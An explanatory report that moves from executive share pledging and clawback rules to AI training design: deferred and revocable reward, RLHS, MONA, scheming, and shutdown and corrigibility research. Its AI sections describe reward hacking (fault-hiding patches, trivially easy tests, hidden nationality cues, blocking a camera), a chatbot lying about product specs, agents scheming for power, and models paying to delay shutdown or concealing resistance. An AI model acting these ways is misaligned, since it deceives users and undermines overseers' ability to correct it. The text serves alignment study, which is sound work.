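Pledging can shorten an executive's horizon even when the loan must be repaid in full, because a margin call depends on today's price. When the shares are at $41, a small fall this month could force the executive to sell, even if the company's prospects in five years are excellent. This gives the executive a new reason to cut research to raise this quarter's profit. Pledging may also have a benefit, since impatient executives demand more pay for waiting and being able to borrow makes the wait easier.

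### Taiwan's limit on pledged votes

The best evidence on pledging comes from Taiwan, where companies must disclose each pledge within five business days. *Shareholder Wealth Consequences of Insider Pledging of Company Stock as Collateral* (Dou, Masulis and Zein, 2019) covers all companies listed there from 2003 to 2013. Insiders at about half of these companies pledged shares at some point.

In 2011 Taiwan passed a law under which insiders who pledge more than half their shares lose the voting rights on the excess. Dou and colleagues compare companies where the law threatened insiders' control with similar companies where it did not. By the end of 2012, insiders at the affected companies had reduced the proportion of their holdings that they pledged by 24 percentage points. These companies' shares did up to 2.5 percentage points better in the three days around the law's passage. Over the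 next two years, their market value relative to assets rose by up to 9.6% compared with the other companies.

Dou and colleagues conclude that pledging reduces the value of companies. The timing of the law change supports this conclusion, because insiders didn't choose it. But the law also made it harder for insiders to keep control while borrowing heavily, and investors may have welcomed insiders' weaker control in itself.

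They then test two ways pledging could do harm. One is forced selling. In the 2008 crisis, insiders who had pledged shares reduced their holdings more than other insiders at the same company. Where large shareholders had pledged heavily and their holdings then shrank, share prices fell 21.6 percentage points more than at similar companies without pledging. Some of these insiders may have sold because they knew of other problems at the company, so forced sales may not explain the whole difference.

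Pledging can also make executives too cautious, since a safe company is less likely to trigger a margin call. Companies with more pledging spend less on research and equipment and diversify more, especially if a controlling shareholder has pledged. This is only a correlation, and companies might also cut research spending to support the current share price.

Insiders' pledges may worry the company's lenders too. Shen and Zhang (2025) also use a Taiwanese legal reform, and argue that these pledges can raise the company's borrowing costs.

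### Pledging in America and the case for founders

In the United States, 19% of S&P 1500 companies had insiders who pledged shares in 2012, according to HR Law Canada's *Share pledging is linked to higher corporate misconduct in China* (2024). ISS-Corporate's *Share Pledges Lose Popularity as Companies Clamp Down* reports that among S&P 500 companies, which are larger, the proportion with at least one director or executive pledging shares fell from 13.9% in 2017 to 10% in 2022.

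In 2008, margin calls forced the chief executive and co-founder of Chesapeake Energy to sell $569 million of shares while the price dropped by 40%. Financial markets were in crisis at the time, so the sale can't account for all of that drop.

Founders have the best case for pledging. A founder may have nearly all their wealth in one company and need money for taxes, a house or another business. Pledging shares lets them borrow that money while keeping the votes and the risk that come with the shares, so it may be better for their incentives than selling. Selling would weaken their control, and the founder of a young company might lose it before a long-term plan has had time to work.

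Dou and colleagues found that share prices fell by 0.77% on average when a controlling shareholder announced a large pledge, and by 0.97% when the shareholder used the loan to buy more shares. Investors seem to have seen these purchases as a way to tighten control rather than as a sign of confidence.

Pan and Qian (2024), in *Firm financing through insider stock pledges*, suspect that particular market conditions explain the harm from pledging that earlier studies found in the United States and Taiwan, and they study mainland China to see whether the harm is general. The harm probably depends largely on the size of the loan. A founder who borrows 5% of the value of their shares will almost never face a margin call, while one who borrows 50% may face one in an ordinary bad year. Allowing pledges up to a low limit would preserve most of the benefit for founders, but it makes less sense for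 shares granted as pay, because the company wants executives to wait for that money.

### Disclosure rules and company bans

American law requires companies to disclose their hedging policies but doesn't ban hedging. Section 955 of the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to make companies disclose whether employees and directors may hedge the company's shares. The SEC did this in 2018 through Item 407(i) of its disclosure rules, which lists collars, swaps, prepaid variable forwards and exchange funds. A company without a policy can comply by stating that it generally permits hedging.

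The SEC's November 2026 proposal on executive pay doesn't list Item 407 among the rules it would amend, so the hedging disclosure would stay. A separate proposal, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), would amend Item 407, but it concerns shareholder proposals, not hedging. The executive pay proposal does list Item 403, which requires companies to disclose the shares that directors and named executives have pledged. If companies name only two executives, as the SEC proposes, investors may learn less about pledging by other executives.

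British rules require banks to have staff promise not to use personal hedging or insurance to undermine the link between their pay and risk, whereas American executives may insure themselves against a clawback. The promise is hard to enforce because a bank may never learn about a contract that an employee signs with someone else.

Outside banking, most large American companies now have bans of their own. Davis Polk's *Study Reflects Key Trends in Governance and Executive Compensation Practices* reports that by 2014, 91% of the 250 largest disclosed a policy against hedging and 66% disclosed one against pledging. Item 407(i), which came later, can't have caused most of the hedging policies. Shearman & Sterling's *2018 Corporate Governance & Executive Compensation Survey* found that 93 of the top 100 companies banned hedging outright and 67 did the same for pledging.

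The Society for Corporate Governance's *Insider trading policy practices* (November 2025) reported that 95% of the insider trading policies in one survey restricted hedging and 88% restricted pledging. In August, the Society had reported that 94% of policies prohibited hedging and 90% prohibited pledging. ISS-Corporate's figure for pledging is lower, at 68% of S&P 500 companies, but it counts only those that ban every form of it.

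Proxy advisers have pressed companies to act on pledging in particular. ISS added pledging to its governance ratings in 2013, and by 2016 it was the fifth most common reason ISS opposed a director's re-election, as Dou and colleagues note. Companies still make more exceptions for pledging than for hedging. In the 2018 survey, every company with a hedging policy banned hedging outright, while 15 of the 82 with pledging policies allowed pledging with approval or in limited circumstances.

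## What deferral and clawback would mean for an AI agent

Developers of AI agents face a problem much like the one deferred pay addresses. Suppose an agent maintains a company's software, and its developer scores each repair by whether the program passes its tests that afternoon. A patch that only hides the fault gets the same score as a real repair, even if the program fails six weeks later. The developer could wait six weeks before scoring the repair, or correct the score if the program later fails.

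Many such agents learn partly by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a person or a program gives the result a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward, such as one repair or one game. Training often discounts later rewards, giving them less weight than earlier ones.

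### Reward changes the agent

An executive who expects $1 million in four years may take more care now. A training reward has its effect after it arrives, by changing how the agent acts later. The agent doesn't have to expect or want the reward. If the developer scores the repair six weeks late, the score still makes real repairs more likely next time.

Unlike a company that defers an executive's pay, the developer therefore doesn't have to increase the reward to make up for impatience, dislike of risk or a good offer from a competitor.

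Alignment researchers disagree about whether agents also come to pursue reward itself. Some see reward only as something that shapes the agent. Suppose a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may then have no tendency to press the button that delivers its reward, because pressing it doesn't put rubbish in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people try to have as many as possible.

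This argument is stronger for a robot that starts out knowing nothing about rewards. A language model has already read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether this happens, using copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

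1. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one programming style and the user or developer preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed.
2. They gave both versions the same programming tasks.
3. They measured how much more often a version used a style when its documents said that the grader preferred it.

The difference grew during training, while the models' response to the other authorities changed much less. In honesty tests, what the grader supposedly rewarded had far more effect on whether a copy from late in training admitted failure than on whether an early copy did.

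So reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on what it believes the grader rewards. The experiment doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else.

Most companies with voluntary clawback policies seldom used them. A developer's threat to revise scores might influence an AI agent that acts on its beliefs about grading, even if the developer never carries it out. Other agents would learn only from the revisions the developer made.

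### Deferral, malus and clawback in training

| Tool | For an executive | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Pay later | Score the action after seeing its consequences |
| Malus | Cancel before vesting or payment | Lower a provisional score before using it in training |
| Clawback | Recover after payment | Retrain the agent on corrected scores |

Suppose the patch gets a provisional score of 0.9 on the first day. If the program fails before the developer has used that score to train the agent, the developer can lower it to 0.1, and the agent never learns from the mistaken score.

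Clawback is harder because an executive can return $400,000, but an agent has no store of past reward from which the developer could take back 0.8. The developer could train the agent again with a low score for the patch, which should make similar patches less likely. But the first score may also have made the agent more inclined to hide faults in general, and the developer may have trained it on its later work too. To remove the whole effect, the developer would have to go back to a copy saved before the mistake and repeat all the training since. The later the mistake comes to light, the more training there is to repeat, so catching errors at the malus stage is even more useful with agents than with executives.

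Nobody seems to have published a proposal to model AI training on clawback. Researchers have discussed a similar approach, in which the developer trains the AI immediately on a best guess of the reward and keeps revising that guess as more information arrives.

### Why the first score is often wrong

A developer who could describe good work completely in advance would have less need for late corrections. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare rewards with contracts, which almost never cover every circumstance. Rewards are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers can't think of everything, extra detail takes effort, and some things are hard to measure. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race.

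People fill many of the gaps in contracts with shared norms. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because breaking it could lose them money, their reputation or their self-respect. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Executives' contracts also rely on shared norms when they allow malus for "serious reputational damage". Modern language models contain far more information about such norms than the robots of 2018 did, but that doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow them.

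Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take two lessons from the economics of contracts. The first is that a weaker reward for a measurable task can be better. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get less creative teaching, and a self-driving car with a large reward for speed may make less room for other drivers.

The second is to "sell the firm to the agent", which for an AI system means including the owner's wider results in its reward. A system that labels photographs for a social network might also be rewarded for advertising revenue and penalized for bad publicity. This resembles paying executives in shares and has a similar weakness, because advertising revenue depends on many things besides the labels.

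### What the delay costs

With a discount factor γ, training gives an action credit for this total:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The table shows how much a reward of 1 counts for at different delays.

| Steps until the reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

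With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a harm 1,000 steps away has to be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate gain to outweigh it. The developer chooses the discount factor, whereas a company has to accept an executive's impatience and set the payout date accordingly. Discounting also depends on the number of steps rather than the time elapsed, so if the developer waits six weeks and then attaches the score directly to the repair, the score keeps its full weight.

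The harder problem, which researchers call credit assignment, is knowing which action should get the score. If the program fails after the agent has made 1,000 changes, we can't tell from the failure alone which change caused it. Giving all 1,000 the same low score punishes many good ones.

Luck averages out over enough episodes, but that can take a lot of data. Suppose one action raises the final score by 1 on average, and every step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If an episode has 10 steps, the developer needs roughly 80 episodes with the action and 80 without it to detect its effect at about two standard errors. If an episode has 1,000 steps, the developer needs roughly 8,000 of each.

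The developer may also have replaced the agent by the time a year's results are in. Two lines of research try to give agents long-run feedback without this wait.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an AI system's answers and developers train the system on those judgments. If people judge advice before acting on it, the system can score well by making them too optimistic. In *RLHS* (short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing evaluators the simulated consequences of advice before they judge it.

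One test of RLHS uses a shopping chatbot. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. Under ordinary RLHF, the evaluator rates the chatbot right after the conversation. Under RLHS, the evaluator rates it after a simulation determines what the customer buys and whether it has 8K resolution.

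The researchers trained two small language models, using a larger one to play the customer and evaluator and to simulate the outcome. They collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for each type of advice, which also included restaurants and online courses. They measured the customer's true utility as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that fails the requirement scores −1.
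- Buying something suitable scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

As RLHF training went on, satisfaction rose but true utility fell. The chatbot learned, for instance, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the training used hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction and utility both rose.

The researchers then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people:

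| Average result | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that late feedback can improve advice, though the purchases were imaginary and the outcome was easy to check.

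Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help, provided its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. They accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, complicated chains of events. It is much easier to check a television's resolution than to predict whether a business plan will work. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) simulates the wider social consequences of a model's advice and uses them as feedback. It reports better-aligned models, but describes the framework as a proof of concept.

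Simulated people can also be poor substitutes for real ones. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that language models playing students hardly distinguished between feedback that addressed the student's misconception and feedback that did not. Models that could already solve the problem tended to switch to the right answer whatever feedback they received. A simulated customer might be similarly unrealistic, so the test on real people is important.

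### Approval without waiting for results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the agent's own horizon short. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the long sum of future rewards with two terms:

*r*₀ + *A*

The first is the immediate reward. The second, *A*, is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer should think about the long run but must not look at what happens afterwards. This is like a board paying an executive today for a decision it judges good for the next ten years, and never adjusting the pay.

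An agent trained this way gets nothing extra for setting up a trick that pays off several steps later. The researchers tested the method in three settings where ordinary reinforcement learning produces such tricks:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which even a bad program could pass. With MONA it got a lower training score but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
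- **Judging loans.** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided using only the summary. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. MONA did not, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
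- **Moving boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as flattering a user. It can also keep the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to check.

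The box experiment used a nearly ideal overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that overseer with a model trained to predict good and bad behavior. In the best version, the agent never blocked the camera to get extra reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original data. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study.

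### When the agent can influence the outcome

RLHS gives the evaluator more information about consequences, while MONA withholds it by design. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this disagreement and consider foresight safer for very capable systems. In another version of the loan experiment, they based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the copy to the "right" answer.

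The two results are compatible. The shopping chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so feedback based on that fact is hard to manipulate, but the loan agent writes the summary that determines the outcome. Late feedback is therefore most useful when the agent can't influence how the developer measures success. Executive clawbacks have the same weakness when the people who would lose money help decide whether to correct the accounts.

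This suggests using both methods for the software agent. The developer could score small repairs by whether the program still works six weeks later, as long as the agent can't alter the failure reports. For a redesign of the reporting system itself, it would be safer to have engineers judge the plan before the agent carries it out.

### Goals that outlast the episode

Boards want executives to care about results long after their shares vest, but a very long horizon may be dangerous in an AI agent. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines whether an agent might behave well in training to gain power later. Such an agent would need a goal that extends beyond the training episode.

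Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as all the time over which results can directly affect how training changes the agent. This may differ from what people would naturally call an episode, such as one repair. If a developer scores an hour's work and revises the score a year later, the incentivized episode lasts a year. Deferral, malus and clawback therefore all lengthen it.

Longer episodes give an agent more practice at planning far ahead, but they might also make it more likely to develop a goal with no end date. If training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins within a month, the goals "collect coins this month" and "collect coins forever" may lead to the same actions in training, so either could develop. An agent with the second goal might later work out that it will collect more coins if it appears well behaved until training ends.

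On the other hand, training penalises an agent that gives up reward this month for coins next year, unless the agent hides that preference. A one-month horizon is also far shorter than an unlimited one. The worry is plausible but still mostly theoretical.

Short episodes don't remove the risk either. If a developer rewards an agent today for decisions that seem good for a company's long-run profit, the agent may come to pursue long-run profit. This could happen even under MONA, which removes the training incentive for multi-step tricks but doesn't guarantee that the agent has no long-term goals.

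The March 2026 post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* gives a 55% chance that near-future models that pursue reward for its own sake will care only about reward in the current episode. The other 45% covers models that also care about later reward, including 25% for those that would hide this to avoid being changed.

One reason for the higher figure is that training may involve several copies of a model working on the same code. If each copy gets reward only for its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help the others will score worse. But developers also train models to have a consistent character, which could lead a model to treat reward for any of its copies as its own. The percentages are tentative guesses, and they don't include models with other goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a broader group that includes models that seek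 influence over how the AI behaves once in use.

A developer who wants software repairs to last six weeks therefore has little reason to keep revising the repairs' scores for ten years. Too long a delay mainly wastes money in the case of executives, but with an AI agent it might also encourage goals the developer never intended.

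## Whether revocable reward keeps an AI agent correctable

A correctable agent lets its overseers stop, retrain or replace it and doesn't work against this. Deferred, revocable reward might seem a good way to get such an agent:

1. The agent values a reward that it hasn't received yet.
2. Its overseers can cancel the reward, and the agent knows this.
3. So the agent behaves well while the reward is pending.
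4. So it also accepts correction.

An agent may not value reward at all. If it does, revocable reward can keep it correctable only if the pending reward would still be worth something to it after its overseers replaced it. A higher score in the next round of training would be worth nothing, because a replaced agent has no next round. Money put towards one of its goals might still have value to it.

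Overseers can cancel a reward only for behavior they find out about. The threat of cancellation therefore encourages the agent to look well behaved, which often but not always requires behaving well. The last step of the argument is the weakest. If replacing the agent cancels its pending reward, the reward gives it a reason to avoid replacement, just as unvested options make the chief executives in Laux's model fear dismissal.

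Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that in current tests most trained models accept interruption when the instruction is clear, though a few do so unreliably. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's work into another such test.

### How much of the reward the agent must keep

A simple condition shows when the threat backfires. It is an illustration, not a result from the research literature. Suppose the pending reward is worth *V* to the agent. If the agent accepts correction, it keeps a share *s* of the reward. If it resists, it keeps everything unless the overseers catch it, which happens with probability *d*, and then it loses everything. Accepting is worth *sV* and resisting is worth (1 − *d*)*V* on average, so the agent accepts only if:

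*s* ≥ 1 − *d*

Suppose an agent's reward is worth 100, and overseers catch resistance to correction 80% of the time and then take the whole reward away. Resisting is worth 20 on average, so the agent has to keep at least 20 when it accepts correction, or the reward gives it a motive to resist. If it would lose everything by accepting, only certain detection removes that motive, because even a 1% chance of keeping the reward is better than none. If it would keep everything, the reward gives it no motive to resist, however bad the overseers are at detection.

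The condition doesn't depend on *V*. Doubling the reward doubles the value of both accepting and resisting, so a bigger reward doesn't make the agent more willing to accept.

The size of the reward matters once the agent also wants something it can get only by continuing to run. If that thing is worth *G* to the agent, resisting correction is worth (1 − *d*)(*V* + *G*). An agent that would keep its whole reward by accepting correction then accepts only if *V* is at least *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

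| Chance of catching resistance | Share the agent must keep if only the reward matters | Reward needed to outweigh another goal worth 100, if the agent keeps all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | About 5 |
| 80% | 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 90% | 900 |

Letting a corrected agent keep all its reward resembles good-leaver terms for an executive whom the board replaces through no fault of their own. This suits many corrections, because developers will often replace an agent only because they have a better one. But they will also need to correct agents that have done something wrong, and letting those agents keep everything would reward them for it. The condition allows a compromise in which overseers who catch resistance 80% of the time cancel up to 80% of a misbehaving agent's reward if it accepts correction, and all of it if they catch it resisting.

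### Paying the agent exactly what it would lose

Researchers have studied a more exact version of full preservation for years. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The threat gives the AI a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation instead.

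Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed this problem for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Its designers start with one function for normal work, *U*ₙ, and another that favours shutting down, *U*ₛ. The simplest combination uses *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ if somebody does, with a fixed score for shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that if this score is too low, the agent will give up some utility to prevent the press. If it is too high, the agent will give up some utility to cause the press, and might do harm on purpose to get itself shut down.

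They therefore add a correction, *f*, to the agent's score after a press:

*f* = E(*U*ₙ if nobody presses) − E(*U*ₛ if somebody presses)

Both expected values (E) depend on what the agent has done so far. If the agent expects 100 from normal work and 10 from shutting down, *f* is 90, so it expects 100 whether or not the button is pressed. If it later expects 150 from normal work, *f* rises to 140. The agent never gains by giving up reward to change the chance of a press, and it shuts down once somebody presses the button.

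But the correction also compensates the agent for outcomes it ought to avoid. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown button would lower its expected score for normal work from 100 to 99. If the machines ignored the button, pressing it would lead to a disaster with a *U*ₛ score of −1,000, but *f* would then rise to 1,100 and bring the total back to 100. The agent doesn't make the machines obey, because it prefers 100 to 99. By the same reasoning, it won't accept even a tiny loss of expected score to keep its successors correctable.

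Another flaw is that the agent can gain by "managing the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it arranges for the button to be pressed after tails, the coin always shows heads when nobody presses, so the correction gives the agent 10 after tails too. An executive would have a similar incentive if severance pay equalled the average bonus of executives who kept their jobs, because in a bad year the executive would earn more by being dismissed than by staying.

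Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expected values might solve the coin problem. They are less hopeful about the machinery, because the method works by compensating the agent for what it loses. Ordinary good-leaver terms avoid part of this problem because they preserve an award fixed in advance, whose value doesn't rise to offset damage the executive has done.

### Concealment, hedging and overseers who do nothing

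A penalty that depends on discovery encourages concealment. In the example, an agent that resists correction gains *V*/100 for each percentage point it takes off the chance of detection, so a larger reward gives it more reason to hide its resistance. Executives who would have to repay a bonus are similarly reluctant to agree that the accounts were wrong.

Soares and colleagues argue that adding a penalty for deception doesn't solve this, because the agent then has a reason to search for ways to mislead people without incurring the penalty. They also argue that designers shouldn't build a system that runs such a search, even if they expect it to find nothing.

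Overseers can weaken an agent's motive to hide its mistakes by letting it keep more of its reward when it reports a mistake than when they discover the mistake themselves. Unlike a company bound by Rule 10D-1, an AI developer is free to do this. The agent should still end up with less than if it had made no mistake, because otherwise it would gain by making mistakes and reporting them.

The agent may also find a way to secure its reward against cancellation, or to alter it, much as an executive hedges unvested shares. Suppose it has ensured that the overseers can never cancel three quarters of its reward, so that only the remaining quarter still depends on its behavior. With an 80% chance of detection and another goal worth 100, a reward of 25 was enough to make the agent accept correction, but now the reward must be 100. The overseers may not know that the agent has secured part of its reward.

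Finally, somebody has to revoke the reward, so the *d* in the condition is the chance that the overseers notice resistance multiplied by the chance that they then act. If they notice 90% of the time but act on only half of what they notice, *d* is 45%, and an agent that resists still keeps at least 55% of its reward on average. Boards have often left executives' pay alone after serious failures, and a developer whose best-selling model misbehaves may be just as reluctant. Developers can improve their record by acting consistently, but they may lose the ability to act as agents become more capable. As *d* approaches zero, no realistic reward can outweigh the agent's other goals.

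### Agents that don't care how long they run

Another approach is to give the agent no stake in when it stops. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that indifference is too fragile for this. If an ordinary agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, it will prefer the long run as soon as that becomes slightly more productive, and may then resist shutdown, or it may seek shutdown if the short run becomes slightly better. Soares and colleagues therefore need a correction that keeps changing to hold the two exactly balanced.

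Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent picks whichever of two 100-step runs earns the user more money, but it chooses at random between a 100-step run and a 200-step run, however much better one of them becomes. People also have incomplete preferences like these, though they may sound irrational. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer the mint with chips to plain mint.

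Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will act as if it couldn't change the probability of shutdown at any moment, so it has no reason to give up anything to avoid being shut down, even if its goals are badly wrong.

To train this behavior, developers give the agent a series of identical tasks and lower its reward each time it repeats a run length. They also prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as it can within that length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) found that this works for simple agents collecting coins in small grid worlds.

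*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to larger networks and to language models. In the grid worlds, agents could press a button to delay shutdown. On unfamiliar grids, the specially trained agents collected about 74% of the coin value available for the run length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for ordinary agents. The researchers suspect that choosing the run length at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

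The language models answered written questions. In one, the model has to summarise a legal case and has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It can put some effort into raising the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its work would then score 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. That raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5 but makes the work worse whether shutdown is early or late, so an agent of the kind Thornley wants would decline.

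In October 2026 the researchers corrected the language model results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* after finding that the original results were partly due to the order of the options. The table shows how often each model paid to delay shutdown in the new version.

| Model | All gains, ordinary training | All gains, Thornley's method | Small gains, ordinary training | Small gains, Thornley's method |
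|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

All four models moved in the right direction, which is encouraging because the training never included questions with uncertain shutdown times. Extra randomness alone can't explain the change, since it could not have pushed two of the models below 50%. But on the main test, the models still paid to delay shutdown in about two thirds or more of their answers. They were also small models choosing between two written options, which is very different from being an agent with real work to finish.

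Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices too much performance. An agent that could collect far more coins by running longer will still choose the short run about half the time, and the loss grows without limit as the long run offers more coins. The measure of usefulness in these experiments doesn't capture this loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Thornley argues that the agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but no experiment has tested this yet. The loss should be small where people decide how long an agent runs, and much larger where the agent has to judge whether another hour of work is worthwhile.

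The method also doesn't guarantee that the agent's successors will be correctable, a gap it shares with utility indifference. One reply, in a discussion of the paper, is that exact copies of the agent would share its neutrality, and that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to create other successors in secret.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

An agent might also accept shutdown because it treats the human's decision as evidence about what the human wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to satisfy a human's preferences but is unsure what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

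Suppose that, by the robot's estimate, the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of doing 10 of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is and stops the robot only when the action is harmful, waiting for the human's decision is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch working, even without the threat of a penalty.

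This changes if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, which is still better than acting. But a robot that is 95% sure of the action will wait only if the human is wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers can make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain asks too often to be useful.

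What the robot is uncertain about also matters. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and open to evidence on the question, but it will still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) makes a similar point with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only about which colour people like best.

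Even an AI with the right goal may sometimes do better by not asking the user before it acts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two the code is for. Code for the old system does little harm on the new one, but code for the new system crashes the old one. The average result is worth 1 if the AI always asks, and 1.75 if it asks only when the code is for the new system and otherwise runs it.

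If the AI could tell the user which code it has, the user could make every decision and the result would be worth 2. The obvious remedy is therefore to have agents report everything relevant before they ask for permission. But Garber and colleagues warn that giving the human only somewhat more information, or letting the human and the AI communicate only a little, sometimes makes it best for the AI to ask less often.

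Thorstad thinks the underlying idea still holds, at least for catastrophes, because an agent that cares at all about what people want should treat an urgent request to stop as a sign that something may be badly wrong. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help with an agent that doesn't care what people want.

### Paying AI systems and keeping the promise

Some researchers propose paying AI agents whose goals are quite different from ours. An AI that rebelled would lose its future pay, so this still involves a threatened loss, but the AI would also have something to gain by cooperating.

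Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Suppose an AI could rebel with a 50% chance of winning the whole universe. An AI that valued every dollar equally would cooperate only in return for more than half the universe. Forethought's example AI gets a utility of 1 − exp(−0.01*w*) from wealth of *w* dollars, so its utility can't exceed 1, and rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5. If it thinks people are 51% likely to keep their promise to pay, a promise of about $394 is enough for it to cooperate. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day.

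The sum is so small because the AI is extremely risk-averse, a trait developers would have to train into it successfully. If the AI were too risk-averse, it might, for example, prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to a riskier salary. Whatever the sum, a deal works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. Forethought accepts that this rules out deals with AIs powerful enough to be almost sure of succeeding.

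An AI might not believe the promise of a reward. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* calls credible commitment the central bottleneck. An AI can't sue for its money, and it may have good reason to suspect that an offer is just another test. The paper suggests donating the payment to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools to judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. This is very close to deferred pay with malus, except that the doubts about the delay are mainly the recipient's.

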